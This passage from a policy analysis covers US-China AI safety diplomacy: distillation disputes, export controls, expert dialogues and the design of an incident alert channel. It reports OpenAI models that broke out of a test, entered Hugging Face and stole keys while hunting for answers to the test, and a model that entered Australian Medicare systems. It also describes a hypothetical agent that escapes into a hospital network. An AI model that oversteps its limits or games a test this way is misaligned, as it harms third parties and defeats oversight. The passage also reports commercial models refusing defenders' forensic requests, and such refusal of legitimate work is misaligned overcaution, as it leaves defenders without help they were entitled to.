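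The two governments may also mean different things by safety. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Chinese idea of AI safety also includes the Party's political control over what models produce. It therefore disputes the written claim by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that China cares about the same risks as Americans do, calling this an "imagined convergence". Shared phrases have misled the two sides before. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing*, shows that both governments adopted the term "strategic stability" in May, but only China took it to include respect for its "core interests", above all on Taiwan.

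Chinese research suggests that scientists there, at least, are genuinely concerned about dangerous models. The number of frontier AI safety papers published in China each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI that Thorbecke cites. Companies have done less. Only five of China's ten leading developers published safety test results with any of their models over the past year.

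### The dispute over copied models

American officials also suspect Chinese companies of copying American models to build their own. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and of training their own models on the answers. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The US National Security Agency then issued an advisory on 8 September 2026, twelve days before the AI Dialogue first met. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese firms and that Anthropic separately attributed campaigns to seven labs.

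Xiao gave a Chinese response in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* (2026), arguing that Washington has turned distillation from a technical and commercial question into one of national security. Distillation is a common technique of uncertain legal status, Xiao writes, and American companies have used similar methods on one another. Two days after the essay appeared, the State Department told its diplomats worldwide to raise the copying of American models with other governments, according to the introduction to a reprint of the essay.

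Anthropic agrees that distillation can be legitimate, and AI companies routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Xiao's defence of the technique does not address Anthropic's complaint, which is about fake accounts and violations of its terms of service. It is hard to attribute 16 million exchanges to ordinary customers. But that count comes from Anthropic, which competes with the labs it accused, and it covers only the labs' requests, so it doesn't show how much their models improved.

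American officials have firmer proof of theft in the case of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national whom a federal jury convicted in 2026 of stealing confidential AI technology from Google. Ding had founded a company in Shanghai and promoted its ability to reproduce Google's computing infrastructure for use in China. On 19 October the US imposed sanctions on that company and four investment entities, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The case does not show that Chinese models in general depend on theft.

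These accusations make technical exchange harder. An American official who thinks Chinese labs copy whatever they can will hesitate to share even a safety test. In China, the accusations look like preparation for more restrictions, and sometimes they have been. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model close to the American frontier, Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies. China's commerce ministry accused the US of double standards and "AI hegemonism", as Xiao recounts.

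### China's warning about Claude Code

A July 2026 dispute over Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, resembles the spiral on a small scale. Anthropic bars people in China from using its products, but many reach them through proxy services. On 8 July, a vulnerability database affiliated with China's industry ministry warned that some versions of the tool contained a "security backdoor" that could send users' locations and identity-related details to Anthropic without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). The week before, the Chinese technology company Alibaba had told its staff that it would ban the tool.

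*China Warns Users of 'Security Backdoor Vulnerabilities' in Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026) reports that Alibaba's engineers had found Claude Code checking for Chinese time zones and certain features of the user's network. Anthropic denied that this was spyware. An engineer on the tool called the check an anti-abuse experiment and promised to roll it back, according to Pakistan Today's *China warns of backdoor in Anthropic Claude Code* (2026). The company also said it had never authorised anyone in China to use the tool (Chow, 2026, *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks*).

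Both descriptions could be true of the same code. A company that wants to find banned users has to look for signs of where they are. Anthropic had accused Chinese labs of using thousands of fake accounts only five months earlier. But a foreign program that checks without asking whether it is running in China looks a lot like surveillance to a Chinese regulator, and Beijing had already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips.

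The official response was fairly restrained. The database advised users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code, as a security agency normally would. Xiao still counts the warning, along with American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters, among the "reciprocal actions" that could undermine the AI Dialogue, which met ten weeks later.

### Are export controls a form of AI safety?

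Zilan Qian, who writes on AI policy in both countries, has argued that Americans should stop describing chip controls as a safety policy. Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* sets out Qian's case before contesting it. Qian describes American researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese people and assumed that they would support it. They might not, because people's views depend on where they sit (in a Chinese saying, "your butt decides your head"). Qian argues that calling the controls a safety policy makes other safety work look like part of the same campaign against China, so Chinese experts become less willing to listen to any of it.

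The reply is that controls are a safety measure because they limit how many actors can build powerful AI, and so reduce the risk of a catastrophe that could end humanity. On this view, controls also determine who those actors are, so people in the countries that lose out have no reason to welcome them, but cooperation is still possible. Different organisations usually handle controls and cooperation, with the US government and RAND working on controls while groups such as METR, which tests AI models, and Concordia AI talk to Chinese developers. Chinese companies also have their own reasons to avoid a disaster. The reply's analogy is nuclear policy, in which countries try to stop the spread of weapons while cooperating on the safety of power plants.

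The two writers agree on more than their titles suggest. The reply accepts that controls hamper engagement somewhat, praises Qian's practical advice and tells American researchers not to expect Chinese help. They still disagree about whether reducing risk is enough reason to call a policy "safety". Qian's position is stronger for anyone who wants an agreement, because if Americans themselves call the denial of chips "AI safety", a Chinese official has good grounds for reading a proposal for AI safety cooperation as a request to accept that denial.

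The reply's division of labour is also less clear in practice, because Anthropic both researches safety and campaigns for chip controls. The nuclear comparison isn't quite right either. Most countries without nuclear weapons signed a treaty that promised them civilian nuclear technology in return for not building weapons, but China has accepted no such bargain over chips. The reply does propose something similar, in which the US would stop selling chips to China but let Chinese companies rent compute under monitoring for dangerous uses. But the US restricted rentals in November 2026.

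### How far should a restriction change an official's mind?

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when a restriction ought to make an official more suspicious. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 50% chance that an American safety proposal is sincere and a 50% chance that it is a pretext for holding China back. If the proposal is sincere, the official expects tighter chip controls to follow with probability 0.6, since a sincere government may still want to stay ahead. If it is a pretext, the probability is 0.9. Washington then tightens its controls. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives:

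P(sincere, given tighter controls) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40

The official's belief in American sincerity falls from 50% to 40%. The table compares this with two other cases.

| What happens | Probability if sincere | Probability if a pretext | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington tightens controls | 0.6 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Washington leaves controls alone | 0.4 | 0.1 | 80% |
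| Washington tightens controls, as it would have done either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% |

The fall disappears in the last case because the controls are equally likely whether or not the proposal is sincere, so they are not evidence either way. That may describe the chip rule of November 2026, since the Commerce Department wrote it and the Treasury runs the AI talks. A Chinese official who thought the rule was coming whatever the Treasury wanted had little reason to think worse of the Treasury's proposals. Likewise, American officials should treat China's protest against chip controls in Geneva as only weak evidence that it did not take AI risks seriously, since it would have protested either way.

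Restraint changes the official's mind far more than tightening does, because the official expected tightening. This helps explain why Xiao asks both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a dialogue. A government that valued the talks could usually wait a few weeks, so a restriction imposed just before a meeting is stronger evidence of how much a government values the talks than the same restriction at another time.

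Further rounds of controls could lower the official's belief more. If each round were independent evidence with the same probabilities, a second would lower it to 31% and a third to 23%. But if every round follows from one settled policy, the later ones would lower it only slightly.

The example leaves out mixed motives, which are probably the most realistic case. Geopolitechs points out that if Washington makes its own companies submit their most powerful models for review before release, it will want China to do the same so that Chinese models do not catch up. Such a proposal would reflect sincere concern about the danger and also protect the American lead. It would at least burden American companies, which would be less likely if safety were only a pretext. Chinese experts who tell the US to regulate at home first are, in effect, asking for this kind of evidence of sincerity.

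### What Chinese readers are told about AI risk

Chinese technology media are more receptive to Western warnings about AI than the official commentary suggests. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026), by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays on advanced AI. 85% of the sources took no position on the essays' arguments. One essay is by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who campaigns for chip controls and describes the Chinese Communist Party as a grave threat. A popular Chinese account still summarised it faithfully and called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

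This is some evidence against Qian's worry that supporting export controls discredits everything else a person says about safety. But Chinese editors often removed the parts most likely to cause offence. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the US and China, a central theme of all four essays, and for Amodei's essay the figure was 18%. One financial news site published a nearly complete translation without the paragraph that singles out the Party as a threat. According to the study, individual writers and editors made most of these cuts on their own initiative, not on state orders. Many readers therefore saw the warning about AI without the accompanying hostility towards their government, so their calm reaction is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to the full text.

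The study also covers what journalists and commentators wrote, not what officials think of proposals from the US government. A ChinaTalk poll came closer to the officials by asking veterans of government dialogues and people in current Track 2 talks to rate twelve possible topics, partly by whether official talks could make progress on them. Because that question is about prospects, experts could rate a topic as hopeless either because they distrusted the other side's motives or because it was technically difficult.

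## What decoupling does to contacts between researchers and companies

Officials who negotiate about AI rely on other people's groundwork. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that people in government have no time for "100-hour dialogues" and 50-page studies of every question. Decoupling has made that groundwork harder and has separated companies more than academics. The longest-running expert dialogue still meets as often as it did before 2025, but there is little sign that either government uses what it produces.

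### What unofficial contacts supply

A promise by the two governments to report any serious "loss of control" of an AI system would be worth little if they meant different things by the phrase. Experts from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) ran into this problem soon after starting a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. They wrote glossaries to solve it, as members explained in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025).

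Dialogues also help each side get to know its counterparts. Chris Meserole, who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, credits this to dinners, side conversations and a decision to publish nothing for the first few years. Edelman points out that governments can disown anything the experts suggest, so the experts can try out ideas that a serving official could not raise.

Comparable test methods matter because a government told that a foreign model has passed a safety test needs to know what the test measured. The Brookings–Tsinghua group began more simply, with each side writing memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole considers these memos among the most useful things the group did, because a country that thinks its rival doesn't see the dangers expects the rival to rush ahead, and is tempted to cut corners too. The group also played war games about accidents with military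 AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of them, wrote the scenarios so that either country could have caused the accident, and sometimes put Americans and Chinese on the same team.

Contacts can also provide early warning of what the other country is building. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, made this case for official talks. Chu said that talking shows Americans China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and mentioned exploiting the vulnerabilities. Some Chinese experts already fear that joint testing would be a cover for gathering intelligence, and remarks like Chu's support that fear.

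### How restrictions cut these contacts

Xiao, the Tsinghua scholar who finds that researchers have fewer chances to meet, wrote in September 2026 that they need video calls or meetings in third countries, and need to be able to take part without worrying that it will make later travel harder. In January 2025, Xiao had told the Brookings audience that the dialogue became more difficult as sanctions increased. That remark directly supports the erosion hypothesis, and it comes from someone who has attended since the first round. But Xiao doesn't name any researcher who stayed away or any meeting that failed to take place.

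Sanctions on institutions have also affected safety researchers. In February 2025 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence helped launch a Chinese network for AI safety research, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). A month later the US put the academy on its Entity List. Americans can still meet the academy's staff and read their papers, but they may need a licence to send it software or unpublished technical material. A cautious university lawyer could easily decide that a joint project isn't worth the trouble.

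Company bans restrict Chinese researchers more than American ones. Anthropic bans users in China, so a Chinese safety researcher cannot openly test Claude, whereas an American can download most of the leading Chinese models and examine how they work. The imbalance is greatest for Mythos, which Anthropic's Project Glasswing makes available to selected organisations so that they can find and fix flaws in their software. The project excludes Chinese organisations, so Chinese banks and power companies have to wait for others to produce fixes. Anthropic has an obvious reason to exclude Chinese organisations, since attackers could also use the model to find flaws.

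China is also outside the international network of government AI safety institutes, whose members compare test methods and try them out together. This is partly because China had no comparable body until 2025, when its own network appeared as a loose coalition rather than a single institute. Its exclusion from the international network probably matters more to an eventual agreement than the other exclusions do. Treasury Secretary Bessent expected the AI Dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, and China would enter that exchange without the practice American allies have had.

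### Has research cooperation grown?

The China Focus essay, a runner-up in a student competition, argues that cooperation on AI governance research "intensified" after Trump returned to office. It gives plausible reasons: private foundations pay for most of the work, no international scientific body does it instead, and many of the researchers know one another from earlier jobs. But the essay doesn't count joint papers or people at meetings, so it cannot show that cooperation grew.

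The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue seems to have held steady. The first round took place in October 2019, the 12th in February 2025 and the 14th in February 2026. Rounds were held about every six months, both before 2025 and during the year of the tariff and rare-earth fights. Attendance has not changed much either. The essay puts the delegations at nearly 40 experts, and Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round of "U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that over 40 members came to the latest round, in Munich.

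This dialogue was unusually well protected. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, two private foundations funded it and the teams met in neutral countries, so neither a budget cut nor a US visa refusal could easily stop it. Its survival is poor evidence that more ordinary contacts, such as a doctoral student's year abroad or a conversation after a conference talk, could survive too.

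The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists instead of security experts. The US-based Safe AI Forum has held five meetings since October 2023, at Ditchley Park in England and in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Participants in Beijing agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to develop weapons. The Shanghai meeting, in July 2025, dealt with AI systems that deceive people. Its participants included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

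Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, connects the two research communities between meetings. Its founder, Brian Tse, was an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI when the centre was at Oxford. Concordia has written reports with the Carnegie Endowment and run the safety forum at Shanghai's World AI Conference. Its English newsletter, AI Safety in China, collects Chinese experts' views, which gives foreign readers some early warning without anyone having to travel.

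Newer and broader meetings have also taken place. In October 2025, former officials and experts spent four days in Beijing discussing chips, AI and other subjects, and agreed on recommendations for both governments, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025). Before the May 2026 summit, Kelly and Beall tested ideas in Shanghai and Beijing about loss of control over AI, as they describe in *Ahead of Beijing*.

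Xiao's September essay mentions both a "growing number" of Track 2 dialogues and shrinking chances for direct contact. These can both be true if organised meetings are multiplying for a few dozen regulars while everyone else sees less of their counterparts. In that case, the governments keep the counterparts they already know but lose the wider contact through which they would meet new ones.

### Two definitions of "loss of control"

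In the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary, each team writes its own definitions so that the other can see how they differ. In February 2025 the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). None of the definitions is official.

The entries for "loss of control" show why this is useful. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American team has since extended twice, defines it as a situation in which humans "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) also covers a system that fails to operate as its users intended. An AI agent that strays outside its task is therefore out of control under the Chinese definition even if an engineer could switch it off at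 any moment, but it may not be under the American one.

The Chinese entry also includes "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists could learn from a model how to build them. Americans would usually call that misuse. If an incident channel used the phrase without defining it, Beijing could expect alerts that Washington had not thought to send.

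### Whether officials took up the experts' work

The best evidence of influence is Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said that keeping humans in control of nuclear launches had been a point of agreement in the dialogue, and that its members were proud to see the presidents endorse it. He did not say that the presidents got the idea from them. The United States had already made the commitment for its own arsenal in 2022, so the experts may only have shown that China would accept it.

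Other Track 2 work seems to have had no effect. In 2021 the Carnegie Endowment and a Shanghai institute warned that a cyberattack could be mistaken for an attack on nuclear command systems. Jiang (2026) writes that the two governments' later agreements reflected neither the warning nor the dialogue behind it.

Officials may not be using the glossaries either. The American glossary had an entry for "strategic stability" by January 2026, yet four months later the two governments adopted the phrase with different meanings. The Munich round in February also worked on "loss of control", but when official negotiators met in September, they put off until November the question of what counts as a serious loss of control. Officials may have read the experts' drafts, but nothing they have published shows that they did.

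The route to officials looks shorter in China. Tsinghua CISS does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries, though the commerce ministry now reports on the AI Dialogue. Chinese agencies also sent people to a meeting with the Asia Society and other Americans in Beijing in August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). (In Track 1.5 dialogues, officials meet unofficial experts.) The China Focus essay argues that in Washington, the people who attend such dialogues rarely mix with those who brief Congress on AI strategy. Kahl and Ryan Hass, who moderates the dialogue's public events, both served Democratic presidents, which is unlikely to help them reach Trump's officials.

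### Where the two countries' documents agree

Experts looking for topics to discuss can also compare what each country tells its own people about AI. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* compares 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, which Siddiqui and colleagues collected in April 2024. The documents include laws, standards and company papers, but not international declarations, in which governments tend to be polite. Researchers who read both languages sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy each passage discussed. Two of them then graded how much the Chinese and American documents overlapped on each topic.

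| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | Users not knowing how a system works; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, academics and others |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; models nobody can interpret | Testing models; outside audits; licensing or registration |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure to outsiders; limits on data and compute; liability |

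Agreement is strongest on topics that neither government would dispute. The topics with weak agreement include disclosure, which any exchange of alerts would require, and limits on compute, which the two countries openly dispute.

There was also less agreement on dangerous capabilities than the "moderate" grade suggests. American documents addressed how much a model would help someone build a weapon, compared with what they could already find online. A Chinese state-linked institute's model tests classed hazardous chemicals as illegal content, in the same category as gambling and pornography. One draft of a Chinese standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft did not.

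The comparison is now dated on both sides. Its American half relies heavily on a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025. China has since moved closer to the American concerns, with a government framework, quoted in the Tsinghua glossary, that covers both weapons knowledge and AI that escapes human control. The paper recommends that the two governments discuss how to test for dangerous capabilities and how to keep those capabilities from non-state actors. It would leave compute thresholds and model registration to Track 2 talks, and ordinary product safety to standards bodies.

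### Which safety knowledge is safe to share

Joint research can be risky even on a topic that suits both sides. Bucknall and colleagues consider whether cooperation in four areas of technical safety would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm. They favour work on shared protocols and on ways of verifying an agreement. Evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear abilities are especially hard to share, because the questions may contain the information a government most wants to keep secret.

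By these criteria, the Brookings–Tsinghua memos on how AI fails were about as safe as technical exchange can be. They described dangers without explaining how to build anything, and each side gained if the other became more careful. Methods for controlling how models behave are a harder case. Training on human feedback came partly out of safety research, and it is now one of the ways companies turn a raw model into a product. An American who shares a better version with a Chinese lab may make that lab's model both safer and more competitive. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the American fears an accident in China compared with falling behind China.

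### The Hugging Face attack

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's defenders used a Chinese model to help them. The company's own account is more limited than the story people have told, in which China's AI stopped a runaway American one.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack that began when a malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's machines. The AI agent behind the attack then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. To find out what the agent had done, staff submitted its commands to leading commercial models, but the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2, an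 open-weight model, on their own computers. AI agents analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a task that would usually take days.

When Hugging Face published this account, it did not yet know that the attacker was a group of OpenAI's models. According to Fortune (2026), the models had been taking a test called ExploitGym and were searching Hugging Face's datasets for the answers.

GLM-5.2 did the forensic work. Hugging Face separately lists the steps that ended the intrusion (closing the flaw, rebuilding machines and replacing the stolen keys) and does not credit the Chinese model with any of them. The model's analysis did identify which keys the agent had touched, so Xiao's claim that the agent was "contained with assistance from" a Chinese model is a stretch but not absurd. The headline *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) goes too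 far. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), a Global Times report, describes the model's role more accurately in its opening lines, then quotes Chinese experts who take the episode as proof that blocking technology cannot deal with global risks.

The case supports cooperation less than those experts suggest, because nobody had to cooperate. Hugging Face's account mentions no contact with Zhipu, which has been on the US Entity List since January 2025. The listing restricts what Americans can send to Zhipu but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. Hugging Face could have used any capable model that it could run itself, and running the model in-house meant that it didn't have to send the stolen keys to anyone outside the company. The help came from a published model, and publication is one form of exchange that continues even when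 researchers cannot meet.

Governments can still cut it off on their own side. Under the US order of October 2026 against Chinese AI, a civilian federal agency that suffered the same attack today would have to find another model.

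## How an AI incident alert channel would work

Each government has described the incident channel in a single sentence. The White House promised "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes almost identical wording from the Chinese text. Treasury Secretary Bessent added that either side should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said on 10 November that the wider dialogue is partly meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

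Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, classifies the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. The channel would have no enforcement or verification, and a government could stay silent about an incident without breaking any promise.

### From the laboratory to its government

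The developer may not be the first to notice that a model has escaped. Hugging Face detected the July attack before it knew that OpenAI's models were behind it. In June, another OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Bessent's channel carries alerts from the model's home country to the victim's, but because the victim may know first, its country also needs to be able to send questions through the channel.

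The laboratory then has to judge whether the event is serious enough to report. Without an agreed threshold, the channel could carry too many reports. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu, cites a British research centre that recorded 306 cases of AI escaping control in July. If every such case were reported, officials would receive about ten a day and would soon stop reading them.

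Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American negotiators proposed alerts only for incidents that threaten national security. This would reduce the number of alerts, but the sender would decide what threatens the receiver. Wang says the main unsettled point is who decides, and that Beijing does not want one side to set the threshold alone. A more practical test might be whether the other government would suspect an attack if it discovered the event on its own. A silent intrusion into a power company would meet that test even if it did no damage, but a chatbot deleting its own user's files would not.

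Next, the laboratory has to tell its government. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap" because companies and universities understand the models, but only officials can manage a crisis with another state. Existing reporting rules may be too slow. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, gave developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents and 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Those reports don't go to the Treasury, which runs the AI Dialogue.

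Any company has reasons to delay a report that could bring lawsuits, and decoupling adds more reasons. A Chinese laboratory that reported its model had broken into an American network would give Washington grounds for sanctions, which Bessent has already suggested for Chinese AI companies. An American laboratory might have to report that its model had found an unknown flaw in hospital software, which would reveal both the flaw and the model's ability to Beijing. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested starting with limited, nonsensitive technical information, EconoTimes reports.

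### From one government to the other

Neither government has said who would send or answer an alert outside working hours. Xiao proposes starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies, which could grow into a fuller crisis system. A duty officer would need advance permission to send a factual notice, or ministries would delay it by arguing over the wording. Washington may also resist a firm duty to report. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

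The receiver must check that the message comes from the other government and not from a hacker or the escaped AI system. Exchanging codes in advance and calling back over a second route would help. Keeping the channel off ordinary networks would help it keep working if the incident disabled them. *Call me maybe*, a study of hotlines for the charity adviser Founders Pledge, warns that existing lines could fail during cyber operations, when governments might need them most.

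Authentication proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. Decoupling makes American alerts harder for China to verify, because Chinese engineers cannot openly test Claude or Mythos and so have little basis for judging whether such a model could have done what the message describes. Americans could more easily check an alert about a published Chinese model.

Finally, the receiver has to decide how to respond, and nothing the two sides have published requires it to act. It could disconnect the affected machines and ask for more details, or it could treat the alert as a confession and retaliate. It may have little time to decide. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) describes a case in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, leaving a government minutes to decide whether the other country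 has attacked it.

A real near miss in spring 2026 happened differently. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts CNN's report that the US military quickly prepared to intercept the ship. Wang writes that aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and found it baseless.

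The September channel would probably not have helped, because until then nobody in charge knew there was an incident to report. Asking Beijing about the ship might have helped, but only if the Americans had been willing to reveal their suspicion and believe the answer. CNN published the story two days before the New York talks. Neither government has connected it with the channel.

### Why the Moscow line worked better than the Beijing ones

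During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. That December, the US wrote a working paper on reducing the risk that an accident, miscalculation or failure of communication would start a war. According to Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), the paper led to the hotline agreement of 1963.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a text link, not a telephone, and operators at both ends tested it around the clock. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American carrier aircraft were heading for the area. An AI alert would likewise explain an alarming event before the other side reached its own conclusion.

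The United States and the Soviet Union traded little when they set up their hotline in 1963, and the West was withholding advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Technological separation therefore does not prevent rivals from running an alert line. But both governments owned their nuclear weapons and understood roughly what the other's could do. AI is a harder subject for an alert line because private companies develop most frontier AI and many people can run a published model.

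Washington and Beijing set up a hotline in 1998 and a military line in 2008 (Ruhl, 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). According to an article in War on the Rocks, Beijing rarely uses such links when a crisis breaks out. Calls went unanswered in 1999 and 2001, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon. The Chinese ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

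The Moscow and Beijing hotlines probably differed more in how each government used them than in their equipment. Moscow received messages whatever the state of relations, while Beijing has treated taking a call as a political favour it can withhold. A text link reduces this problem, because a message can arrive even if no leader wants to talk. The AI channel could also use text, with duty officers who acknowledge every message and a rule that an acknowledgement does not count as a concession.

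The record with China also includes an apparent success. American officials reportedly used the military line to reassure Beijing during a war scare in 2020, according to Ruhl's Lawfare article. Ruhl also warns that most crisis messages are classified and that nobody can know what would have happened without them. The case is encouraging because an AI alert would also offer reassurance. But the 1999 embassy bombing is a closer match. The damage had already been done when Washington said it had hit the building by mistake, and many Chinese did not believe it.

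Ruhl suggests an AI line could build on the existing ones. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the presidents also agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. Sharing the military lines would save time, but the AI channel might then stop working whenever Beijing suspended military contact.

### Whether definitions must come first

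In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche uses the Cold War contacts to point out what the new channel lacks. According to EconoTimes' summary of his article, the two countries have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves an alert and no common understanding of how to respond to one. A technical event could therefore still look like an attack. These gaps could do more harm than leaving the line unused, because a government that expects alerts may read silence as guilt when the other side thought the event too minor to mention.

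Other writers, though not replying to LaRoche, would open a channel sooner. Xiao's contact points could start work before the two sides agree on thresholds. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, want regular contact before any emergency. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, American and Chinese security experts have also proposed human control over consequential cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

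Yuyuan Tantian argues that the two governments cannot coordinate if they disagree about what a major risk is, but also that without notifications they will have no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop. The second point suggests that definitions might improve as the governments use the channel.

Cold War history supports starting early. The hotline opened in 1963, but Washington and Moscow did not agree until 1971 to notify each other of accidents that might involve a nuclear detonation. The Liberty message showed that the line was useful in the meantime. LaRoche's objection is stronger for AI, because a "serious" model failure is much harder to recognise than a nuclear detonation. The two governments could still begin with a few events that nobody would dispute are serious, such as a model entering a hospital, power grid or military network in the other country, and add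 others later.

### An escaped agent in a hospital

Suppose an AI agent being tested by an American laboratory escapes its test environment on a Saturday night and enters a hospital network in Chengdu. It is searching for medical data that would help it pass its test, much as OpenAI's models searched Hugging Face for answers. It copies passwords and slows the hospital's scanning system, and doctors postpone operations. The hospital's engineers can see only that someone is attacking them from a rented server in Singapore.

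If no alert arrives, Chinese investigators may trace the attack to an American company by Monday. Stolen passwords and a foreign server fit an intelligence operation just as well as an accident. Washington would then be explaining the incident only after being accused, and its explanation would look like an excuse.

Now suppose the laboratory notices the escape within an hour, stops the agent and finds the hospital's address in its logs. It calls an American duty officer, who immediately sends a message to Beijing. Chinese officials may still suspect a cover story. But if the message gives the agent's network addresses and the time it stopped, the hospital can compare them with its own records. The hospital can do this without knowing anything about the model, so the check works even between countries that cannot inspect each other's systems. A match would confirm what happened but not why,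 and a spy agency could send the same details to disguise a failed operation.

Governments could share an incident's cause, effects and handling without revealing company secrets, according to experts cited in Easy Mandarin News' *The U.S. and China Plan to Establish a Communication Channel* (2026), a retelling of the news for language learners. The first message would need less detail, since the cause may take days to establish.

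| Minimum contents | Use to the receiver |
| --- | --- |
| Sender, authentication code, time and incident number | Shows that the message is genuine and links later updates to it |
| What happened, when, and which systems it reached | Tells the receiver where to look |
| Whether the agent is still active and whether the sender can stop it | Shows how urgent the danger is |
| Network addresses and stolen accounts to block | Limits the damage and lets the receiver check the account |
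| Whether the sender's government ordered or knew of the action | Gives a clear statement about intent |
| What the sender does not yet know | Stops a later correction from looking like a lie |
| A contact who can answer now, and the time of the next update | Gives the receiver a reason to wait |

The message can leave out the model's design and how the model got in. The hospital will eventually need to know which flaw to fix, but disconnecting a machine is enough for the first hour.

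Decoupling would complicate the next stage. If the hospital had hired 360, the security firm that the US put on its Entity List in 2020, the American laboratory might need a licence to send it unpublished technical material. Doctors would have to wait for their scanners while lawyers checked the export rules. The Commerce Department could avoid this delay by issuing a standing licence for incident data in advance.

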